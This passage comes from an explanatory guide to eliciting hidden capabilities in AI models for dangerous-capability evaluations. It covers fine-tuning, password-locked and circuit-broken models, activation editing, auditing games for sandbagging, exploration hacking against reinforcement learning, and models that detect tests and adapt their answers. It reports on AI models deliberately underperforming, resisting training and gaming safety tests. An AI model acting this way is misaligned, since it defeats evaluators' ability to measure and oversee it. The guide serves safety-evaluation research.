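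The evaluator should then repair the fault and rerun the affected tasks. Discarding them is easier but leaves the kind of doubt that surrounds Opus's 14 or 28 points. The evaluator should also decide what counts as a fault before looking at the scores. METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that treating real failures as spurious can lead evaluators to overestimate a model. Starace used a good rule, under which a program restarted runs that ended in a technical error but never those that ended in a wrong answer.

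Next, the evaluator compares scaffolds on the tuning tasks. Reasonable candidates are the inherited scaffold, a plain ReAct loop, the provider's own features for keeping and condensing history, and one design with a planner or a rater. All of them should have the same tools, and the evaluator can test changes to the tools separately. Prompts need some retuning for each scaffold, or a good design may lose because of a badly worded sentence in its prompt, as nearly happened with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

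Small comparisons rarely settle which scaffold is best. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but that was only 4 of 15 tasks and was not statistically significant. Even with Starace's 86 questions and three attempts at each, the margin of error on a difference between two scaffolds was typically 7 to 10 points. An evaluator with fewer tasks should keep the best two scaffolds instead of choosing one. If success is easy to verify and the budget covers both scaffolds, an attacker could run both and use whichever works, so any task the model solves with either is within its reach.

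The last step is to extend the budget on the held-out tasks. Long runs are expensive, but the evaluator can start with, for example, 10 million tokens per task and continue only the runs that haven't finished. The hardest tasks will use most of the money. Ndzomga saves money by dropping tasks that fewer than 30% of earlier agents solved, which suits leaderboards but would remove the tasks on which a first success matters most. Both scaffolds should be tested in this step, since one that does worse with a small budget may do better with a large one.

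The evaluator can stop when several doublings in a row have added nothing and few runs are still hitting the limit. If the money runs out before that, the report should give the score as a lower bound and state how many points the last doubling added.

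## Fine-tuning a model to bring out a capability

Better prompts, scaffolds and budgets leave a model's weights unchanged. If the model strongly tends to refuse a task or do it badly, an evaluator could try hundreds of prompts without finding one that overcomes this tendency. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can remove the tendency.

Fine-tuning also replaces much of the guesswork of prompting with calculation, so the evaluator doesn't need to know why the model was doing badly. A person writing prompts has to imagine what might help, try it and look at the score. A training program compares the model's output with a good answer, calculates how a small change to each weight would make that answer more likely, and changes all the weights accordingly.

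Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate as a professional would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden if a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator doesn't know it. They cite an earlier finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

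### Demonstrations and graded attempts

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers, to make those answers more likely. It can work with anything from one example to several hundred, so it often takes little compute. Finding someone to write the answers is harder. Few people can write them for dangerous tasks, and nobody can if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of every available expert.

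Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to grade attempts, but no demonstrations. The model tries each task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This method suits hacking, where a program can check whether an attack worked, much better than laboratory work, where a real check would mean running the experiment.

The model also has to succeed occasionally, or there are no correct answers to reward. In expert iteration, a simple version that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model attempts 640 problems once each and then trains on the best 64 attempts, so fifty rounds take 32,000 attempts. The program grades each attempt as right or wrong and breaks ties at random. A model that solves 10% of the problems therefore trains on about 64 correct answers in the first round, while one that solves 1% trains on about 6 correct answers and 58 wrong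 ones.

Both methods require either access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service, where the customer supplies the data and the provider does the training. Reinforcement learning on a hacking task also requires running the model with its tools thousands of times.

### Password-locked models

Natural cases of hidden ability are hard to study because researchers know of only a few. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made their own, called password-locked models. They took a strong model, usually a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights, and for most tasks trained it to do the task better. They then trained a much weaker model to imitate it, so that the weak model would at least make a proper attempt. Finally, they trained another copy of the original strong model on answers from both. For each problem x, it learned to respond as follows:

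x → the weak model's answer

password + x + password → the strong model's answer

The locked model performs like the weak one unless the prompt contains the password. The researchers then tried to restore its full performance without the password. They used its score with the password to determine how much performance there was to recover.

| Task | Problems | Weak model imitated | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
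|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Pythia-1B | Close to full ability, from a handful |
| Competition maths | 12,500 | Pythia-1B | Close to full ability, from a handful |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Pythia-1B | Quick gains, but well short of full ability |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | Pythia-7B | Close to full ability, from a few hundred |

On the first three tasks, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU needed more demonstrations because each answer is one of four letters, which carries at most two bits of information and is easy for the model to memorise.

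The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Fine-tuning on reference explanations recovered only part of the hidden ability to explain errors, probably because the strong model had learned this skill through reinforcement learning, which works better on this task than training on those explanations. Fine-tuning on the strong model's own demonstrations recovered nearly all of the hidden ability on every task. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked model above Llama-7B's own score but often left it far below its full ability, regardless of how many were used.

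Demonstrations of one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others. Training on 512 demonstrations from one branch of maths, or one level of difficulty, worked as well as training on 512 from the whole set. In a model locked on both maths and coding, demonstrations of one also unlocked the other. This usually held even when each field had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. On MMLU, how well unlocking carried over to other questions varied by subject.

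An evaluator might therefore be able to unlock a dangerous ability with harmless examples from a neighbouring field, though that may have to be a field in which the model is also performing below its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on fields absent from the locking data helped little, even though the lock had spread to those fields.

Reinforcement learning was less dependable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors, but did much worse in maths, because Pythia-1B solves so few of those problems that a model imitating it hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. A model locked to output random text produced no useful outputs to reward. Adding supervised training on medium-quality demonstrations often produced high scores in fewer steps.

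A lock added by fine-tuning may be superficial and therefore easy to remove with more fine-tuning. To test this objection, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

### Locks that resist fine-tuning

For their 2025 benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues strengthened a password lock by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the model to divert its own internal processing when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the benchmark's results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning brought out hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. Steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations (the values its layers compute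 while processing a prompt), failed on those questions. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation.

Le and colleagues dispute the result for steering. Their own method, grafting, sets part of an activation to a target value instead of adding to it:

h → h − (h·v)v + t\*v

Here h is the activation, v is the direction that best separates honest answers from withheld ones, and t\* is the average position of the honest answers along v. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, and fine-tuning closed 90% to 103%. On three of the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, grafting closed 99%, 94% and 44%.

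Grafting needs access to the activations and a few examples of the same model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have. In experiments on one small model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the activation had moved about 60% of the way to its honest value, then jumped. Other methods that move the activation only halfway may therefore produce no improvement, so a lack of improvement is weak evidence that the model has no hidden capability.

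Circuit-breaking also defeated fine-tuning. On a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built themselves, fine-tuning closed at most 19% of the gap, although the model still did nearly as well as ever with the password. Fine-tuning can therefore fail to bring out an ability that the model still has. A longer or better run might have succeeded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) holds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, but an evaluator with a fixed budget can't count on being able to do that much.

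Locked models are most useful for exposing weak methods. If a training recipe can't recover an ability that researchers know a model has, evaluators shouldn't rely on it to conclude that another model lacks one. An evaluator can test the planned training by locking a copy of the new version on a harmless task and seeing whether the training unlocks it.

Passing that check proves much less, because a password is a simple switch, whereas a real model's ability might depend on context in complicated ways, or the model might be choosing to withhold effort. Greenblatt and colleagues also point out that their models had just learned to do the task well, so the ability was easy to bring out. The weak answers imitated good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point it might not have in other cases. Experiments on locked models also can't measure how much harm a real model could do with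 better tools or with training that teaches it something new.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A score that rises after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that the ability was there before. As Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note, a hidden ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way to its final score:

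EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

EDL stands for excess description length. Each ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to one example, using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. An answer that the model confidently predicts takes few bits. L is the average number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to a new example, using the model's predictions after training.

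Suppose two models train on 100 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and end with a loss of 0.2 bits. The first reaches that level after five questions, so it absorbs 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over all 100 questions, averaging 0.9 bits above its final loss, so it absorbs 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably already knew the subject.

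*Bits That Count* reports experiments in which revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example were often enough to reveal it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

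Fast learning during fine-tuning does not prove that the model already had the capability. Donoway and colleagues show that a model can improve sharply at first just by picking up the answer format, and that one example can be enough to determine which of many possible rules applies. An evaluator can reduce the first problem by teaching the model the format on unrelated questions before starting to measure.

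Training on unrelated data provides a second test of whether fine-tuning brought out a capability or taught it. If maths demonstrations improve a model's coding, as they did in experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, they are very unlikely to have taught it to code. If coding doesn't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have a coding ability that the maths data didn't bring out.

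The third test compares the model with one that never had the ability. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, made this comparison for behaviours rather than abilities. They trained five copies of a small Qwen model to misbehave, for example by ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, but only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Five control copies never misbehaved. The researchers could not distinguish the two groups using ten prompt-based attacks.

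The researchers then trained all ten on open examples of the bad behaviour, letting only 5% of the weights change. In every pair, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it faster. This difference disappeared when too few weights could change, because neither model learned anything, and when too many could, because both learned the behaviour. An unmodified model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gave a similar result. An earlier search had caught it claiming to have run code that it had not run, and with 5% of the trainable weights, it reached 64% of its full-training level for this behaviour. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found.

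Applying this test to a dangerous ability would require a control model with similar general capabilities that lacks the ability, and evaluators rarely have one. Kane and colleagues also say they have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

Whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability or teaches a new one matters most when attackers can only send prompts to the model. A hidden ability is then dangerous because someone may find the right prompt, while an ability the model would first have to learn is mostly out of reach. If attackers can fine-tune the model, both are within the capability ceiling as long as the budget covers the training. The distinction then affects only the cost, since revealing an ability may take a few examples, whereas teaching one may take a large dataset and experts to write it.

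### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

When OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it faced attackers who could fine-tune them. Testing the models only as released would have measured little more than their refusals, which anyone with the weights can train away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

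They imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to improve its skills in each field. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold, and with several open-weight models from other developers. In biology, "High" means a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats.

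Fine-tuning cut refusals to nearly zero without harming the model's general ability. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by a single point, and it was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1.

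Training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints the model never completed a simulated network attack. Training could not help by removing refusals, because the model had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which OpenAI had already tried to train away. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI released the weights.

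The design is much better than testing the released model alone, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short because their training dataset was fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The simple scaffolds may be the most serious weakness in the hacking tests, because scaffolds changed other models' scores so much. The result also covers only 2025 methods, and attackers can apply later ones to the same weights.

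Wallace and colleagues warn that comparing a release with existing open models can be misleading over time. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. They recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can also try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Kimi's launch post describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks because it did not want its open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability.

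Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. The models had to produce working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts per task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released one solved 81.0%. The older K3 solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

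All four percentages are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks, of which the unfiltered version solved 19 and the released version 17. A two-task difference is very little evidence that the filtering did anything. Even if the results differed on only those two tasks, both differences would favor the same version half the time between equally good models. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between K3 and K3.1 Pro is far larger, and it happened despite the filtering. General training in coding probably caused much of that rise.

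Other evidence on filtering training data is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, and suggest that it works best when developers remove a whole scientific field. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, which overlaps heavily with defending and writing software. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues saw no effect on the model's biology scores. However, they were comparing it with a different model, and halving the data is weak filtering.

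For an open release, the more important number is the score after an attacker has put the missing training back. Neither of Moonshot's two scores measures that, although the unfiltered version's 90.5% is a reasonable first guess. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues. It assumes an attacker who chooses the data, the training method and the number of steps. A defence succeeds against such an attacker only if the model stays unable to do harm or loses its general usefulness during fine-tuning. Testing K3.1 Pro by that standard would mean fine-tuning it on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and reporting how much training it took to reach each score.

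### Repeating the training on a new version

An evaluator can reuse an old prompt on a new model version, but has to fine-tune again because the earlier training changed only the old version's weights. The tasks, grader and held-out set can usually stay the same, though the demonstrations and training settings may need to change.

Reusing old demonstrations is especially risky if an earlier version of the model wrote them. Greenblatt and colleagues criticize Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for fine-tuning the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. In their own experiments, a locked model trained on a weaker model's answers often stayed far below its full ability. A new version might score only a little above its predecessor because it was trained on the predecessor's demonstrations. Reinforcement learning partly avoids the problem because the model learns from its own attempts.

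Training settings that work on one model can also fail on another. Kane and colleagues found that the best share of weights to train was 3% to 10% for most behaviours in one model, but 15% to 25% when they compared Gemma with two other models. When Le and colleagues applied their grafting direction from one locked model to another that had learned its lock separately, it closed only 48% to 76% of the gap. The evaluator should therefore try several learning rates and training lengths on the tuning tasks for each new version, instead of reusing the settings that worked best on the old one.

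Outside evaluators can't fine-tune a closed model if they can reach it only through its ordinary interface. OpenAI and the service Tinker offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights, and Kane and colleagues suggest adapting such services for audits. Otherwise, the evaluator can ask the developer to run the training, without revealing the held-out tasks. If neither is possible, the evaluator's report can't support a claim about attackers who might steal the weights.

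### Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning

The main advantage of prompting, Redwood Research notes, is that a developer can train one "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse requests, and use it to test many abilities. Fine-tuning requires separate training for each ability. It therefore makes sense to start by prompting the helpful-only version. If it reaches the danger level on a sound test, the evaluator can skip the fine-tuning.

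If the score is lower, the reasons for failure show whether training is likely to help. There is good reason to fine-tune if the model still refuses, gives half-hearted answers or doesn't know how to use an unusual tool. If most runs fail because the scaffold loses track of the work, repairing the scaffold takes less work than fine-tuning. But when attackers may get the weights, evaluators need to fine-tune the model before ruling out a capability, whatever the reasons for failure.

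Supervised fine-tuning suits an evaluator who has good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning suits one who has a reliable grader. Before starting reinforcement learning, the evaluator should check that the model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes. If it fails 1,000 attempts in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, and a round of 640 attempts would yield at most two successes on average. Training first on easier tasks or a few rough demonstrations can raise that rate.

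### Signs of a failed run

If the model can't reproduce even its training examples, either the settings are wrong or the demonstrations don't suit it. If it reproduces them perfectly but does no better on new tasks, it has probably memorised them. In reinforcement learning, if the reward stays at zero, the model has found nothing to learn from. If the reward rises but the model does no better on held-out tasks, it may have found a loophole in the grader.

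Training can also damage a model, so the evaluator should test its general abilities before and after. If unrelated abilities have dropped sharply, a low score on the dangerous task may reflect the damage. Multiple-choice scores can hide this damage. When Le and colleagues looked only at the letter one circuit-broken model chose, grafting seemed to close 89% of the gap. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35%.

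Even with good settings, one failed run is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. When Le and colleagues repeated grafting with five different random seeds on one kind of lock, the runs closed 8%, 10%, 67%, 98% and 101% of the gap. Fine-tuning may not vary as much, but an evaluator who runs it only once can't tell whether it does. Three runs are a sensible minimum, and the evaluator should choose the one that scores best on the tuning tasks, as with prompts. If the score is still rising when the data or money runs out, the evaluator should report the whole training curve.

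## Checking whether a model is holding back

A model may still score low after careful prompting, a good scaffold and even fine-tuning. The evaluator then has to work out why. The model may lack the ability, which is the only explanation that supports a rule-out claim. But the elicitation may also have been poor, or the model may have refused the task or been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

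### Four causes of the same low score

| Cause | What should raise the score | What the failures look like |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Only teaching, such as many demonstrations or doing part of the task for the model | The same errors on harmless tasks that need the same skill |
| Poor elicitation | A better prompt, tool or budget, on harmless tasks too | Lost tool output, runs cut off at the limit, answers the scorer couldn't read |
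| Refusal | A helpful-only version of the model | Open refusals or vague advice, mostly on harmful tasks |
| Sandbagging | A few correct demonstrations, or a change in what the prompt implies about the test | Plausible errors that appear in some contexts and vanish in others |

A matched set of harmless tasks makes these predictions easier to test. Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks and 100 debugging tasks that need the same tools, and that earlier models scored about the same on both. The new version scores 60% on debugging and 20% on hacking. A broken scaffold is an unlikely cause because it would have lowered both scores. If the helpful-only version scores 55% on hacking, the cause was refusal. If the helpful-only version also scores 20%, the model may lack some knowledge specific to hacking, or it may be sandbagging. The evaluator can then fine-tune the model on correct demonstrations.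 A jump to 55% after four demonstrations would suggest that the model already had the ability, while a slow climb over hundreds would suggest that it was learning the ability from them.

If the new version scores 20% on both sets, the comparison can't distinguish a bad scaffold from real weakness or from sandbagging on both sets. The evaluator then has to repair the scaffold and repeat the test.

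No test can directly show that a model lacks a capability, so evaluators can only rule out other explanations for its failure. Testing the model on easier versions of the task helps. A model that fails to interpret a simple crash report probably isn't hiding the ability to exploit the underlying bug, unless it is also failing the easier tasks on purpose.

Refusal and sandbagging also overlap. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about dangerous biology and found that some knowingly answered wrongly to avoid disclosing harmful information. Counting refusals would miss these answers. They are sandbagging in the sense used here, even though they come from the caution that developers train into their models.

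### The auditing games

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well evaluators can catch a sandbagging model. A red team of three or four people from AISI and FAR.AI, a research organisation, prepared five models. It trained some to underperform on at least one test unless the prompt contained a password, which the referee could use to confirm the hidden ability. The others were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

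A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made them. It could compare each model with a weaker one known to be benign. The team had 160 person-hours in the first phase to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, and 80 more in the second, when it could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

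| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The percentages it gave may overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% on every sandbagging model and at most 50% on every benign one.

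Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made its mistakes look genuine. The blue team did better in an easier practice game, where one sandbagging model made obviously intentional errors. Benign models also looked as if they were sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the weak reference model with extra layers that did nothing, but the investigators expected a larger model to be more capable and found its repeated failed commands suspicious.

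Prompting was even more misleading, because many prompts, including unrelated ones, raised the scores of benign models as much as those of sandbagging models. The team never found a principled way to tell whether a higher score came from the prompt sensitivity described earlier or from a hidden ability.

Probes were the best method of the first phase. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, here to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's probe scores were clearly elevated on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

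In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on one correct transcript of a task. This raised Cedar's scores above its scores with the password. But training on one transcript also raised the score of Baobab, a benign model, by 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the team still believed that Baobab was sandbagging on those questions.

Training can give false reassurance, as it did with Oak. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking task, so they trained it on reasoning and coding tasks instead, saw no improvement in hacking and cleared it. After the game, the researchers found that training on a single hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so a gain from training doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that demonstrations in one field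 often unlocked abilities in another. The same happened with Cedar, which held back broadly, but testers can't rely on this transfer when a model holds back on only one kind of task.

Training the models not to refuse revealed no hidden capabilities, and most scores fell. A helpful-only version can therefore still sandbag. Taylor and colleagues warn that training only against open refusals might teach a model to underperform covertly instead.

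They recommend that developers fine-tune on the evaluation tasks themselves to remove any sandbagging, even if none has been detected. This is sound advice for a dangerous-capability test, because if a benign model improves, its first score was simply too low. It is less useful to someone who needs to know whether a model is deceptive. The evidence is also thin. The two games covered ten models in total and had one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final game came from the same base model. Fine-tuning might work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, or such a model might be easier to catch if it reasons about its plan in writing.

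### Editing the activations

Several methods from 2026 try to undo sandbagging without training. One is grafting, described earlier, which resets a model's activations along one direction to their honest value. It nearly closed the gap in eleven password-locked models.

Le and colleagues also found that the direction they edit carries over well between subjects. For models locked on two sets of questions, a direction fitted on one set worked about as well on the other, even when one set was school science and the other hazardous biology. Two to five pairs of honest and withheld answers were enough to fit the direction.

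A direction fitted on one way of causing underperformance did not transfer reliably to another. Directions fitted on models prompted to answer badly recovered almost nothing from models fine-tuned to do so, and directions fitted on the fine-tuned models worked only partially and unreliably on the prompted ones. Used as a detector, a direction separated honest from withheld answers almost perfectly on new subjects. When the underperformance was caused in a different way, however, it ranked a withheld answer as more suspicious than an honest one only 42% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

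An evaluator who validates grafting on password-locked copies of a model has shown only that grafting works against password locks. If the real model is sandbagging because of something it picked up in reinforcement learning, the graft may edit the wrong direction and have no effect. A large gain still suggests that the model was holding back, provided that editing a random direction doesn't produce a similar gain, but the lack of a gain is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

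The direction needs to be refitted for each new model version. It also helps to lock copies of the new version in several ways, fit the method on all but one kind of lock, and test it on the kind left out. The result gives some idea of how well the method would work when the cause of underperformance is unknown, much as held-out tasks do for prompts.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, explain why the location of the edit matters. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In their account, early layers put a signal to hold back on one direction, and a later layer combines it with the question and determines the answer. Later layers restore the signal if the edit comes too early, and the answer is already determined if it comes too late. Editing one well-chosen layer worked in 28 of 33 runs, with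 a median recovery of 96%, but it failed at every layer of circuit-broken models. A second method unlocked those models by storing what the model computes when it reads the password and inserting this into later runs, but it requires a password, which testers wouldn't have for a real model.

Another approach is to switch off part of the network. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, varied together when a model was told to answer correctly and when it had an incentive to answer wrongly. Switching off the heads whose links weakened most under the incentive recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random heads in all four models tested, though the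 gain varied by model. Accuracy under the honest instruction fell by at most 1.25 points. The prompt caused the underperformance in this test, so the edit may have worked partly by stopping the model from following its instructions.

Like grafting, all these methods need examples of honest answers. When Le and colleagues built the honest reference without using the password, recovery on a hazardous-knowledge test fell from about 90% to 28%.

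Adding random noise to the weights avoids this requirement, and sometimes disrupts the underperformance before it damages the ability. Noise partly restored a locked coding model's performance in Jang and colleagues' tests, but closed at most 3% of the gap in Le and colleagues' eleven models. Taylor and colleagues found that the best noise level raised accuracy by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't, too small a difference to show whether a model is sandbagging.

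### Resisting reinforcement learning

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* notes that sandbagging differs from many other feared kinds of misbehaviour because the model does badly on purpose. Training that rewards good performance should remove sandbagging, unless the model deliberately avoids the actions that succeed and so leaves reinforcement learning with no successes to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

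In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem N times. The training program then strengthens or weakens each attempt i in proportion to

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. If the model makes 16 attempts per problem and each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 81% of groups contain at least one success. If the model lowers that chance to 0.1%, only 1.6% do.

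Jang and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to build models that resist in this way. A model that had been prompted to underperform returned to normal within 100 training steps, but one that had been trained to underperform stayed well below its full ability for more than 500. Another model passed about 65% of coding tests normally and 20% when the task contained signs of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning restored the performance of a copy that had been weakly trained to behave this way, but not of one that had been strongly trained. In a biology test with a search tool, the locked model improved in ordinary contexts and got worse in those marked as evaluations, although the training rewarded accuracy in both.

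Training raised one model's score on multiple-choice questions from 25% to over 50%, because the model varied its wrong answers and so sometimes chose the right one. A model that followed a fixed rule for choosing wrong answers didn't improve at all. Training is harder to resist when graders give partial credit, because some failed attempts then score higher than others.

These experiments used one family of models and one training method, so a stronger training run might have succeeded. They still show that a flat reward curve can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is holding back.

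Training on demonstrations doesn't depend on what the model tries. Ten steps of supervised fine-tuning raised the biology model from 80% to 98% in the evaluation context. For the coding model, a model less than a third its size produced the demonstrations, which were filtered for high-scoring answers, and about 100 steps restored even the strongly trained copy. This is encouraging evidence that weak supervision can unlock a stronger model, though in Greenblatt and colleagues' result, a weaker model's demonstrations often left a locked model far below its full ability. The filtering may explain the difference, but it requires a reliable grader and a small model that can solve some of the tasks.

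When no weaker model can, the evaluator can start with rough demonstrations, then switch to reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues list this combination as an existing elicitation method, citing 2026 work by Ryd and others.

### When a model recognises the test

To underperform only during tests, a model needs some sign that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two ways a model could use such a sign. It could do worse on a capability test, or appear safer and more cooperative than it is. Most of the evidence concerns the second use.

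Models are recognising tests more often. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (December 2026) summarised an account in which OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. The company supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and internal use, and by using automated agents to look for misbehaviour. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

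Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report published with the model, gives the share of behavioural-audit transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The figures come from a review of the model's internal activity. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the card gives little information about how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader can't correct any score for the effect of awareness.

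Telling a model that it is being tested can affect neighbouring versions very differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, then added a sentence to tell them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who had shown that such cues barely affected Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2. The result comes from a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

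A model's behavior in a test may depend less on whether it knows it is being tested than on what it thinks the test is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual fear that models behave better when watched. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. A capability test could similarly underestimate a model that mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of whether it will refuse, so stating the true purpose in the prompt is an easy thing to try.

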